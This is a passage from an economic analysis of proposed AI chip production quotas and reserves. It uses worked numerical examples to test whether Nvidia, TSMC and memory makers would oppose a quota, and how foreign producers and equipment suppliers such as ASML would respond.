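The running example assumes that factories already exist, but a quota gives producers little reason to build more. Suppose demand doubles and the government then lifts the freeze on the single seller. The seller wants to make 100 chips but has factories for only 50. Building new ones would take two or three years, and until then the seller would keep earning 7,500 a year and buyers would see no benefit.

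Sastry and colleagues consider this a drawback, since governments might later want more chips. Scher and colleagues intend the production limit to prevent excess factory capacity. A reserve that keeps buying chips also keeps factories growing, so the choice between a quota and a reserve depends partly on whether a government wants to be able to expand chip production quickly.

Producers in countries outside the quota could weaken it. Suppose a foreign company can make an equally good chip for 70. It can't compete with a single seller that charges 70, but when a quota raises the price to 80, the foreign company can sell 5 chips. The price then falls to 75, and the single seller's profit drops from 2,400 to 2,200. There are now 45 chips in use instead of 40.

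How likely this is depends on who joins. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the EU, Taiwan and South Korea as possible members of a quota system, which would leave Chinese chipmakers free to expand. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that includes China from the start and blocks most sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a plant for the most advanced AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Barnett notes that production would become much harder to track if it spread to more companies and places. A quota could encourage that spread by raising chip prices.

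Under a freeze, equipment makers such as ASML would lose the orders that foundries place when they expand. Scher and colleagues would restrict equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need the agreement of the whole governing council to sell machines for making AI chips. ASML would have much more reason to prefer a reserve, because foundries would keep buying its machines.

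### Testing the argument step by step

Sastry and colleagues argue in a footnote that chipmakers would oppose a quota. They are more cautious in the main text, where they say only that a quota "could" reduce profits, depending on how much it limits supply. The table below tests each of the four steps in the footnote's argument.

| Step | Accelerators | Foundry work | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some limits raise profits | Barely | Barely, unless TSMC raises prices it now holds down | Yes, in normal times |
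| The regulator's limit may differ from the producers' | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration gives producers power over prices | Yes | Yes, though TSMC doesn't use all of it | Partly |
| A further limit lowers profits | Yes | Probably | Depends on what the limit covers and when |

The regulator's limit on supply may differ from the one producers would choose in every part of the industry, because producers ignore harm to third parties. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies and notes that the expertise needed to make the most advanced chips is hard to copy.

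The argument is strong for accelerators. Nvidia is so close to being the only seller that even the best cap for Nvidia would hardly raise its profit, and the shortage of parts gives it more reason to resist one. But if a reserve bought the chips withheld from other buyers, and paid the higher price caused by scarcity, Nvidia's profit would rise. The conclusion applies to quotas and taxes, but not to every policy that limits the number of chips in use.

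The argument is a little weaker for foundry work. If all foundries competed in one Cournot market, the best cap would raise TSMC's profit by less than 3 per cent, and TSMC is closer to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. It is also short of capacity, and technology executives consistently name chip manufacturing as the bottleneck in their expansion plans, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

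TSMC's low prices are the main reason to doubt that a quota would raise its profits. Suppose the single seller makes 50 chips and charges 60 to keep its customers happy, although they would pay 70. It earns 2,000. If a cap cuts its output to 40 and it keeps the same price, it earns only 1,600. But customers might blame the government rather than the seller for a price rise under a quota, which could let the seller charge 80 and earn 2,400. It is hard to predict whether TSMC would raise its prices in this way. If the quota covered only AI chips, TSMC could also limit its losses by using some of its production lines for phone and laptop chips.

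The argument is weakest for memory, because memory makers could profit from a moderate cap on their own output, unless that output is already limited by collusion or by factories running at capacity.

However, the proposals would limit AI chips rather than ordinary memory, so the memory makers might not get the kind of cap that would suit them. In the earlier example, using the factory space for one ordinary memory chip to make HBM instead could earn a profit of 60. Three rivals with space for 75 chips between them would use 30 of those spaces for ordinary memory, which sold at 90, and 45 for HBM, earning 4,800 in total.

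Suppose a quota on accelerators halves the amount of HBM that memory makers can sell, without changing the profit on each unit. They would use the spare capacity to make ordinary memory, which would lower its price from 90 to 67.5. Their total profit would fall by 20 per cent, to about 3,840. They could still gain from the quota if its designers gave them a share of the production rights, or if they could raise the price of HBM enough to make up for the lost sales.
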